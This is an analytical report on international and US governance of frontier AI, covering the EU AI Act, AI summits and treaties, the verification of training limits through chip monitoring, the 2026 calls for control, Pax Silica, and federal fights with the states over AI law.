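The threats may still influence how the Commission enforces the Act. Nearly all the companies it would fine under the frontier rules are American, and a large fine on OpenAI or Google could lead to tariffs on unrelated exports such as German cars or French wine. The Omnibus left the frontier duties in place despite months of American pressure, which is some evidence that the EU will keep the law, but imposing large fines under it would be harder.

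The legislative channel also affects how well Europe can resist US pressure. A new EU tax needs the agreement of every member state, so Washington has to persuade only one government to block it, and Ireland, Sweden and the Netherlands are among those already reluctant. But Washington could weaken the AI Act only if the Commission proposed an amendment and both a qualified majority of governments and the European Parliament accepted it. A single member state with its own frontier law would lack these safeguards and would face the United States with a much smaller market.

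## Why have multilateral forums produced so little binding law on frontier AI?

The EU could pass the AI Act because its members had already agreed that a majority may bind the rest. No worldwide forum has that power over AI. Since 2023 governments have produced summit declarations, a code of conduct, UN resolutions and one treaty, none of which obliges frontier developers to do anything. The treaty had not entered into force by September 2026.

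### Four summits without a shared limit

Britain held the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to discuss severe harms from the most capable models. Later hosts widened the agenda to include investment, jobs and access to the technology.

| Summit | Who signed the main texts | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, and governments should study the risks together |
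| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers); not China | To work towards shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries, including China and India; not the US or UK | AI should be inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Voluntary cooperation and wider access to AI |

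The Seoul ministers came closest to a rule. They promised to work out what level of capability would make a model a severe risk without safeguards, and to make progress before the next summit. In Paris, governments split over a much more general declaration, as Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* reported. Neither the Paris text nor the New Delhi one set a threshold.

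Smaller groups of countries have produced more specific texts, though no more binding ones. In October 2023 the G7 published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima process. The OECD later began collecting reports on how companies apply the code, and about 20 organisations filed one in the first round. Companies face no penalty for filing a vague report or none at all.

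The national AI institutes, which test models for their governments, formed a network in November 2024 that is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began with ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU but not China. The network is the most practical of these bodies because its members run joint tests and compare methods, but it cannot order a company to hand over a model or withhold one from release.

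### A treaty waiting for ratifications

The Council of Europe's convention is the only text here that governments wrote as law. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reported that ministers adopted it in May 2024, after the organisation's 46 members had worked on it for two years with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States and the Vatican. Countries that join must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

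The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan had signed by September 2026, but only the EU had ratified. sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов'язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* reported that the European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. EU countries have left signing to the Union, so the three ratifications from Council of Europe members will probably have to come from non-EU countries such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine.

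Portfolio gives two reasons for the delay in ratification. The first is that ratifying can require a parliamentary vote, legal checks and new domestic rules, which take more work than signing. The second is that once the convention is in force, a conference of its parties will start interpreting the text and monitoring governments. Until then, governments get credit for supporting a binding treaty and face little scrutiny. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio summarises, calls this "expressive hard law". A signature does have some legal effect, because the law of treaties forbids signatories from defeating a treaty's purpose before they ratify it.

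Even once in force, the convention would do little about frontier models. It exempts national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. It also leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. Its duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but each government may choose how to deal with other companies. A developer training a dangerous model for its own use could therefore fall largely outside the convention. The convention doesn't match what people now want from an AI treaty because its negotiators were writing a human-rights treaty and had started in 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

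### What the UN can do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises research but may not prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military AI. In September 2026 it published its first thematic brief. Secretary-General António Guterres then invited experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to contribute, according to elbalad.news' *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The panel needs their help because the companies hold much of the evidence about the newest models.

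A scientific panel can still make later agreements easier. Governments are less likely to accept a limit if they disagree about whether the danger exists, and many trust a UN body more than an AI company in San Francisco. But the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has published assessments since 1990, and governments that accept its findings still argue over who should cut emissions.

### Countries with unequal stakes

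The General Assembly can pass recommendations on AI by majority vote, but a treaty binds only the countries that accept it. Any rule that would constrain frontier developers therefore needs the consent of the governments that host them, and those governments would bear most of the burden.

Suppose ten countries are considering a limit on AI training, and only two of them have frontier developers. The limit would be worth 20 to each country in reduced danger, or 200 in total. It would cost the two countries with developers 50 each, leaving each of them 30 worse off. The group as a whole would be 100 better off, but either of the two could block the limit if adoption required consensus. The other eight could pay them to accept, but would first have to agree on how much each should contribute.

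Governments also disagree about which problem a forum should solve. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) covers the September 2026 general debate, where Guterres asked for a global framework to manage AI risks, with independent oversight. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, attacked the concentration of power in a few technology companies, and South Korea's Lee Jae Myung worried that AI's benefits would be shared unequally. Emmanuel Macron wanted every region to have its own computing power and models. The United States rejected global control of AI altogether. A text that all of them could sign would have to be very general, which helps explain why the summit declarations became vaguer as they took on more subjects.

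### Eleven years for eleven norms

The UN's talks on hostile computer operations, which began in 2004, are a longer-running example. The first group of government experts ended without agreeing on a report. Later groups agreed by 2013 that international law applies in cyberspace, and in 2015 produced 11 voluntary norms, which the General Assembly endorsed. Under these norms, states should not, for example, knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online, attack critical infrastructure or target another country's computer emergency response teams.

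According to The Indian Express column, the next group met in 2016 and 2017 and deadlocked over self-defence and international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Cuba argued that applying these rules to cyberspace would legitimise military operations there. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two processes on the same subject: a working group sponsored by Russia and open to all members, and another expert group backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the 11 norms in 2021. The two processes therefore took several years and added almost nothing, though the working group did allow every country to take part.

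The column concludes that governments can agree on norms only when the main adversaries take part in the talks. Their participation is necessary but clearly not enough. The same adversaries had already agreed on voluntary norms when their 2017 talks failed over the law that would govern retaliation. Frontier AI talks could follow the same course, with governments agreeing early that dangerous models need safeguards and then deadlocking over what a country may do when another ignores them.

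The norms also did little to stop a determined state. In December 2015, months after the experts had agreed not to attack critical infrastructure, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, and Russia had been a member of the expert group. The column argues that unenforced norms still build habits of consultation and a common language. They do at least give governments an agreed standard to cite when they accuse an attacker.

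Treaty negotiations are also slow relative to AI progress. By one estimate, the computing needed for a given level of AI performance falls tenfold every two years. If that rate had held for the eleven years between 2004 and 2015, the amount needed would have fallen by a factor of about 300,000. Negotiators who fixed a computing threshold at the start of a process that long would find it meaningless by the end. They could avoid this by putting only general duties and a procedure in the treaty and letting a technical body update the numbers, as the Commission can with the EU threshold, but governments would then have to trust that body's future decisions.

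### Can anyone verify a limit on AI?

Arms-control treaties usually need some way for each side to check on the other. The physicist Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary of energy for science, doubts that this is possible for limits on developing more capable AI models. In his Hoover Institution working paper, *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026), he accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their own borders.

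Koonin compares three technologies by how easily outsiders can detect them. Nuclear weapons require enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials, which satellites or International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors can find. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. He argues that AI leaves no comparable trace. A developer may need only "a credit card and a cloud account", and a data centre that trains a language model looks much like one that forecasts the weather. The methods are public, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds.

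This argument is convincing for small models but not for frontier ones. Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), so training such a model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below even the EU's threshold. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days, if each performed 400 trillion operations a second. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw about 40 megawatts. An ordinary credit card could not cover such a run, and few companies make or assemble the chips.

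Outsiders who locate a data centre still need a way to check what its chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed one in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Governments would track specialised chips from the factory, so that nobody could build up a large secret stock. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would compare a sample of snapshots with those records to see whether each run had followed the rules. Shavit designed the system so that developers would not have to reveal their models or data to a rival government.

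Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a secret run uses a share p of a country's chips and inspectors choose n chips at random, the probability that they pick at least one from the run is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the secret run used 1,000 of 100,000 chips, p is 1 per cent, and inspectors who sampled 300 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If the run used only 100 chips, they would need to sample about 3,000 for the same confidence. The method is much better at finding large runs than small ones. It also assumes that the inspectors' list of chips is complete and that nobody has tampered with the snapshots.

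Chip monitoring depends on demanding assumptions. Many chips already in use lack the necessary software, and a country that makes its own chips could leave it out. Monitoring also measures the size and method of a training run, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. As computing costs fall, dangerous models will need fewer chips and become easier to hide. Chip monitoring also can't recover a model once someone has stolen or published it. According to an analysis by TRT World, no major power would accept digital surveillance intrusive enough to make inspections work.

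Koonin is therefore too pessimistic about the next few years. Governments could probably verify a limit on the largest training runs if they agreed to track chips and admit inspectors, and they have a better chance while frontier training remains so expensive. His pessimism is more justified for rules on smaller models, or on how people use a model after its release. The design for hardware verification is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it between rival states.

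Koonin favours narrow agreements, for example against AI systems that design biological or chemical weapons or attack nuclear command networks. He argues that governments could give up these uses more easily because they have few benefits. But his verification argument also applies to these agreements, because if outsiders can't tell what a data centre is training, they can't tell whether it is a weapons designer. His best example, screening DNA orders, works because inspectors check the synthesis company rather than the AI. This suggests looking for physical steps that an AI-enabled attack requires, although cyberattacks have few of them.

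### Benefits that make restraint costly

Verification only helps if governments want to keep an agreement. Koonin expects them to comply only while doing so requires little sacrifice. He points to climate agreements, which impose immediate costs on identifiable groups for benefits that arrive later and are widely shared. An AI agreement would be harder still to sustain, because a country that holds back might lose military as well as economic ground. He adds that outsiders could observe compliance in open societies but not in authoritarian ones, so a treaty might restrain only the countries that others worry about least.

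Koonin's other argument is about domestic politics. Most countries that gave up nuclear weapons gave up something their citizens never used, but limits on AI would delay medical diagnosis, new drugs, better weather forecasts and higher crop yields. Opponents would include oncologists and farmers, and he thinks no government could resist them indefinitely.

This overstates what a frontier limit would take away. A hospital could keep using its current models, and developers could still build specialised tools below the limit. Patients would lose only the improvements that require larger general models, and nobody knows how large those improvements would be. A temporary limit on the biggest training runs would take away much less than a general halt.

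The companies that regulation would burden most directly have also shown some interest in coordination. Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog* reports that OpenAI has supported an international organisation able to slow frontier development when necessary. Anthropic had said a week earlier that slowing AI development would probably be good if it were possible. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. It can also call for a slowdown because it expects none to happen, so the statements are modest evidence against Koonin.

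A stronger counterexample is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out nearly all production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It succeeded partly because companies developed affordable substitutes and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for them. This fits Koonin's rule that countries comply when the burden is small, but it also shows that negotiators can reduce the burden. For AI, they could offer access to the strongest existing models to countries that accept limits.

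### The case against one world regulator

A binding agreement might also be a bad one. Economists who favour decentralised rules have three reasons to worry about a global AI regulator, even if governments could create one.

A mistaken international rule would apply everywhere. Suppose that any new safety rule has a one-in-five chance of doing more harm than good, perhaps because companies learn to train models that pass the required tests without being safer. If ten countries choose rules independently, an average of two will choose a harmful one, and the chance that all ten do is about one in ten million. If a single regulator chooses for all ten, the average is still two, but the chance that all ten get a harmful rule is one in five. In practice governments copy one another, so separate rules offer less protection than this example suggests.

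A single global rule would prevent the laboratory federalism that Oates described, in which governments try different policies and learn from each other's results. If the rule were mistaken, nobody could find the mistake by comparing one country's results with another's.

The third worry is that a majority vote can pass a bad rule. Suppose the limit in the ten-country example is worth only 8 to each country and still costs the two with developers 50 each. The group as a whole would lose 20, but the limit would pass because the eight countries without developers would each gain 8. The problem is the same as when consensus blocks good rules, in that the countries that decide do not bear the costs and benefits in proportion. But the countries without developers can fairly reply that, under separate rules, the two countries with developers make decisions that endanger the other eight, which have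 no vote.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) weighs the case for a central body using the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. It finds that a central body would have more political weight and would spare governments the cost of following many separate forums, which small and poor countries find hardest to afford. But it warns that central institutions can be slow and brittle. Trade talks, for example, took less than a year with 23 countries in 1947, but more than seven years with 123 in the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986. The paper also describes a dilemma in which strict rules put countries off joining, while rules that attract everyone tend to be weak, as the AI summits illustrate.

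They concluded that the answer depends on an institution's design. A central body with a coherent set of tasks could do better than scattered forums, but a badly designed one that governments could not replace might do worse. That is a sensible answer to the economists, because each of their objections applies more strongly to some designs than others. For example, a regulator could set only minimum safeguards, to leave room for experiments. Rules that expire after three years unless governments renew them would limit the damage from a mistake.

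Older institutions also offer partial solutions to the voting problem. The IAEA's board reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. The vote requires a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries and most of the others, and the result binds every party without new ratification. An AI body could similarly require support both from countries with frontier developers and from those without. The two countries with developers could still block a rule, so this would protect them from being outvoted but would not help the eight that want protection from them.

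### The call for control of September 2026

Governments other than those of the United States and China made the most ambitious recent proposal. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the joint statement *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the UN. In it, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the EU, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, declared that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. They asked companies for mandatory testing and independent evaluation before release, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain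 levels of capability.

In the last request, the leaders address the verification problem directly, but they only ask governments to explore it. The statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). As one would expect from Koonin's argument about the benefits of AI, the leaders also did not ask for a pause or slowdown.

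According to Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global për të menaxhuar rreziqet*, the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Britain and France did not sign, so no signatory hosts a leading frontier company. Singapore cannot regulate frontier training itself, and its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the spillover argument in a post quoted in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, writing that safeguards require international cooperation because the risks cross borders.

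The two organisers favoured different channels. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reported that Stubb would personally prefer a new UN body like the IAEA, but had left the form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN. Støre thought the UN's scope was broad and the G7 and G20 were more focused places to make progress. Leaving the choice of channel open probably won signatures, but it also postponed the question that split the cyber talks.

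AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights group, objected that a world treaty would take years while companies carried on as before. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told the news agency AWP that the EU and the United States could act at once by enforcing existing EU law and laws against computer attacks (*Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, cash.ch). Enforcement need not wait for a treaty, but existing law mostly punishes a company after something has gone wrong, and neither the EU nor the United States can enforce its laws against a developer that stays in China and gives its models away.

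Seven weeks later France held its own meeting. On 9 November, leaders and companies issued the Paris Call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies signed. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Canada's Cohere, but not Google or Meta. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but are not on BetaKit's list. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

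The Paris Call has an advantage over the September statement because some of the companies it concerns have signed it. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), they committed to disclose known risks, admit qualified outside evaluators and build in ways to shut a model down. The signatories will also draw on the institutes' network for a common method of evaluation and publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. Outsiders could fairly easily check whether the repository exists and whose results are missing, whereas most summit promises are harder to check. But the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or penalties.

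More than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments in September 2025 to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, as Transformer reported in *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. Neither the September statement nor the Paris Call defined a specific red line.

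## Why did the United States turn against international AI governance?

The United States signed neither the September 2026 call for control nor the Paris Call that followed. Two years before the Paris meeting, its government had hosted a meeting of the national AI institutes in San Francisco. The change of president in January 2025 best explains the timing of this turn, but it explains less of the substance, because Joe Biden's administration had also kept American developers free of binding international limits.

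### Voluntary cooperation under Biden

Biden's main AI policy was Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of safety tests with the government. Days later, Vice President Kamala Harris attended the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the administration set up an AI Safety Institute to evaluate models. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American-drafted resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI that September and hosted the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes in November.

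None of these steps made an American company answerable to an international body. Euractiv reported in January 2024 that American negotiators wanted the convention to leave out private companies unless a government chose to include them. The only binding duty on frontier developers was the reporting rule. Biden had created it without Congress, and his successor could cancel it the same way.

### From Paris to the Security Council

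Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day he took office. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, later described the speech as an attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The administration also renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it continued to test models.

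*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, was the first full statement of the new policy. It argued that too many efforts in the UN, the OECD, the G7 and similar bodies had promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. It called for American diplomats to use those bodies to argue for rules that favour innovation, and did not recommend leaving them. Two weeks later Kratsios (2025), in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, presented the plan to Asian and Pacific ministers as an offer to be their "global partner of choice".

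The United States made its rejection explicit at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 (Lexington Institute, *Kratsios On AI*, a supportive commentary). Kratsios said the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI and that he preferred to work with like-minded nations (Digital Watch, *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*). Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called this a misrepresentation. He said the UN was offering platforms for cooperation and that regulation would stay with sovereign jurisdictions (*U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). Gill was right about the bodies that existed, since neither the scientific panel nor the Global Dialogue can regulate anyone.

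Kratsios repeated the rejection at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, yet the United States endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration. It evidently objected to international control, which a declaration without obligations did not impose.

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the General Assembly that AI oversight was a "globalist scheme", and Kratsios repeated the message to the Security Council a day later. According to MeriTalk, Kratsios said the American people's representatives would legislate and regulate on their behalf, and told other governments, "You should do the same for your people." *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (News, 2026) reports that he also warned that dialogue at the UN must not "drift towards global governance". His objection had a clearer target than it had a year earlier, because two days before his speech Finland and Norway had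 launched their call for control, which raised the possibility of a new institution.

### The reasons officials gave

Part of the officials' case is economic. Trump promised the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" of a technology that many people expect to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Kratsios calls the administration's approach "permissionless innovation", which usually means letting developers release new products without prior approval. If AI speeds up medicine and science as much as he hopes, a year's delay would harm people everywhere. That is a good argument against slow approvals for ordinary products, but a weaker one against publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents, because neither has to delay a release by much.

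Officials also appeal to sovereignty. In New Delhi, Kratsios said that no country could realistically be self-sufficient in AI, and that real sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology" for the benefit of one's people. He reminded his hosts that Trump had repealed a Biden-era export rule that put India in a "second tier" of partners, The Telegraph India reported. Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* lists the accompanying American offers, including volunteer experts on the model of the Peace Corps and new financing through the World Bank and American agencies. Countries that accept may get better technology than they could build. But this definition of sovereignty suits the seller, and Washington can still cut off the supply, as foreign users of two Anthropic models learned in June 2026.

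Guarding sovereignty also does not stop AI harms from crossing borders. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* objected that Kratsios had not explained how it would protect Americans from a pandemic that someone started abroad with AI's help. His advice to legislate at home is also of limited use to a country with no frontier developers. These objections show that countries need some form of cooperation on the gravest risks, though not necessarily through the UN.

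The complaint about bureaucracy is stronger. Kratsios argued in New Delhi that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control". The UN's slow talks on cyber norms are evidence for his view, and his fear of drift resembles countries' reluctance to join open-ended unions in Alesina and colleagues' model. A treaty with a narrow scope and an expiry date would address much of this concern, but the United States has not publicly proposed one for frontier models.

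Another reason is the race with China. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead "by a lot" and that whoever wins in AI wins overall. A rule that slowed only American developers would help China catch up. But this argument does not apply to a verified rule that slowed both countries, and a large lead makes a short delay less risky. If American developers were ten months ahead, to use an invented figure, a 30-day review before each release would use up about a tenth of that lead if all development stopped during the review, and less if development continued. The administration's own chip policy is also hard to reconcile with trying to stay ahead of China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau and colleagues.

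Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, described the AI race in more commercial terms at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He divided it into races to build the best technology, to make American-led systems the global default, and to secure supply chains. International rules could hinder the second even if they never slowed research, because they would set conditions in the foreign markets where American companies want to sell.

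### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Helberg's concern about supply chains led to the administration's largest international AI project. He launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with representatives of Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. VOA reports that the State Department wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could exploit it to pressure other countries. China's dominance in rare earths is the obvious example. In the founding *Pax Silica Declaration*, the members commit to economic security and reliable AI supply chains. They also call trustworthy systems essential to their security, but the project's work is on chips, minerals and energy.

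Pax Silica grew quickly. India signed at the New Delhi summit where Kratsios rejected global governance. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 members as of late June 2026, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. At the June meeting, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity.

Ten of the members signed a more specific text on 15 November 2026, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. VOA describes two areas that the signatories agreed to protect:

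- **Sensitive technology**, which covers goods, software, materials, components and knowledge. The signatories will work together against theft and smuggling that could threaten national security.
- **Critical infrastructure**, which covers the ports, transport, communications, energy and computer networks on which the supply chains rely.

The United States and nine other countries also called for coordinated action against economic coercion and supply disruptions. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* reports that they will set up working groups on innovation policy, AI deployment, supply chains and security.

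The declaration does not limit what any developer may train or release. According to Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"*, it is a non-binding political text that provides no money and assigns no factories. It could still make AI somewhat safer by helping to prevent model theft, since a stolen model is dangerous whatever rules its developer followed. But a supply-chain agreement does nothing about a model that its developer releases without adequate safeguards.

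The European Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands did not sign on 15 November. According to UA.News, Helberg told the Financial Times that he expected them to sign the following week, but no public confirmation seems to have followed by early December. Key4biz reports that Brussels had reservations about vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and possible effects on the EU's freedom to regulate. The last concern is reasonable, because if the signatories define sensitive technology broadly and settle the details later, a European government could come under pressure to match American export restrictions it had no part in writing.

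Washington rejected a global regulator but still wanted international cooperation on subjects and with partners of its own choosing, as Pax Silica shows. In September 2025 Trump offered to lead an international effort to use AI to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons. The administration also continued talks with Beijing on incident warnings, and its testing centre belongs to the network of national institutes that it inherited from Biden.

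This pattern fits Benvenisti and Downs's claim that powerful states prefer narrow agreements without independent officials. It only partly supports their theory, which also holds that powerful states do this to limit weaker states' influence. The United States has now openly rejected a broader arrangement, but its officials have complained about control and bureaucracy, and seldom about weaker states gaining influence.

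### The fight over state laws

Kratsios told the Security Council that the American people's representatives would legislate. Most of the representatives who have legislated on frontier AI are state legislators, and the White House has spent much of the past two years trying to stop them.

Congress can pre-empt state AI rules by statute, but a president cannot do so by executive order alone. Supporters of pre-emption have tried both approaches.

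| Date | Attempt | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | House passed it; Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November to December 2025 | Republican proposal to put pre-emption in the defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to sue states and cut some broadband funds | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
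| March 2026 | White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Recommendation to Congress |
| June 2026 | Bipartisan House draft with three years of pre-emption | Not law |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposal on when federal rules displace state AI laws | Proposal only |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, with pre-emption on transparency, audits and incident reports | One sponsor is rewriting it |

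The Senate's near-unanimous vote on 1 July 2025 to strike the moratorium exaggerates the opposition to pre-emption. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, moved to strike it after a compromise with her colleague Ted Cruz had collapsed. By then the provision was certain to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republicans were again seeking support for pre-emption.

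The shorter version also met resistance. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the June draft, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, did too little about advanced AI. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. One signatory, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, called three years "a lifetime in AI" in Keith's December coverage of a debate on the subject.

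Executive pressure may have worked better than legislation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's broad 2024 law on AI discrimination. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement. The suits may not have been the only cause, since Colorado politicians had been arguing about the law for two years. Still, an expensive lawsuit gives a state a reason to give way even if it expects to win.

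State frontier AI laws have survived this pressure better. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. That December, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. CSIS found that legislators in both states considered requiring outside evaluations but removed the requirement from the final text, in New York after fierce opposition. Illinois lawmakers kept a similar requirement, for yearly audits, in their law. The three laws are similar enough that a company could comply with all of them using largely the same documents.

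Arguments about a "patchwork" of state laws usually concern far more than rules for frontier AI. CCIA, the technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to hiring, of which 131 became law. Its economist estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reported. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expected from faster AI adoption, and the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Even if the estimate is right for AI law as a whole, it is little help in judging rules for a handful of frontier developers, because a dentist or a factory owner who adopts AI has no duties under those rules.

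### Executive Order 14409 and the White House Accord

The administration became more active in domestic AI policy in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, then director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order under which such models would go through a process to prove them safe before release.

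The order Trump signed on 2 June was milder. Executive Order 14409, summarised in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of whether a system counts as a "covered frontier model" and a voluntary framework under which developers let the government examine such models for 30 days before wider release. Trump also ordered the Treasury to create a clearinghouse for fixing software flaws and told prosecutors to prioritise crimes committed with AI.

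Officials nearly issued the order in May but withdrew it over concerns that it would hold back innovation. In the final version, they cut the review period from 90 days to 30 to satisfy industry. Because the test is classified, developers may struggle to predict whether their next model will be covered, and outsiders cannot check whether officials have applied the test consistently. The EU uses a cruder threshold that is public.

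The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September took a similar approach. NDTV Profit lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as its signatories. They promised to use outside auditors, which makes the accord a voluntary counterpart to the audits in Illinois. The two may work alike in practice while every company keeps its word. But if an auditor found a serious problem and fixing it meant postponing an important release, a company could leave the accord, whereas avoiding Illinois law would mean giving up business in the state. According to Tam, several bipartisan bills in Congress would make audits, incident reports and testing before release compulsory, but none has passed.

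### Does the United States have national regulation?

No foreign or international body regulates frontier AI in the United States, but the country has no national rulebook for it either. When Kratsios listed American achievements for the Security Council, he mentioned testing models with the leading laboratories, cybersecurity clearinghouses and guidance on existing criminal law. Congress wrote no new statute for any of them.

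The United States instead relies on a mixture of state statutes and executive discretion. California's law works as a partial national rule because nearly every leading American developer does business there, but the state cannot block a release and receives no classified intelligence. The federal government has more power. It showed in June that it could cut off access to a model, but it did so under export controls not designed for that purpose. Developers can read California's requirements in advance but have much less warning of what federal officials will do.

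This arrangement also weakens Kratsios's advice to other countries. A government that legislates at home might want to accept American safety tests in place of its own, but there is no federal standard for it to recognise. It would have to rely on voluntary agreements that the next administration could drop, or deal with the state governments of California, New York and Illinois.

The arrangement has some advantages. States have tried different rules and copied the ones that worked politically, and CSIS argues that Congress could build a federal law from them. Executive agreements can also change as fast as the models do. But Kratsios's colleagues were trying to overrule state legislators, who are among the "American people's representatives" he praised in New York.

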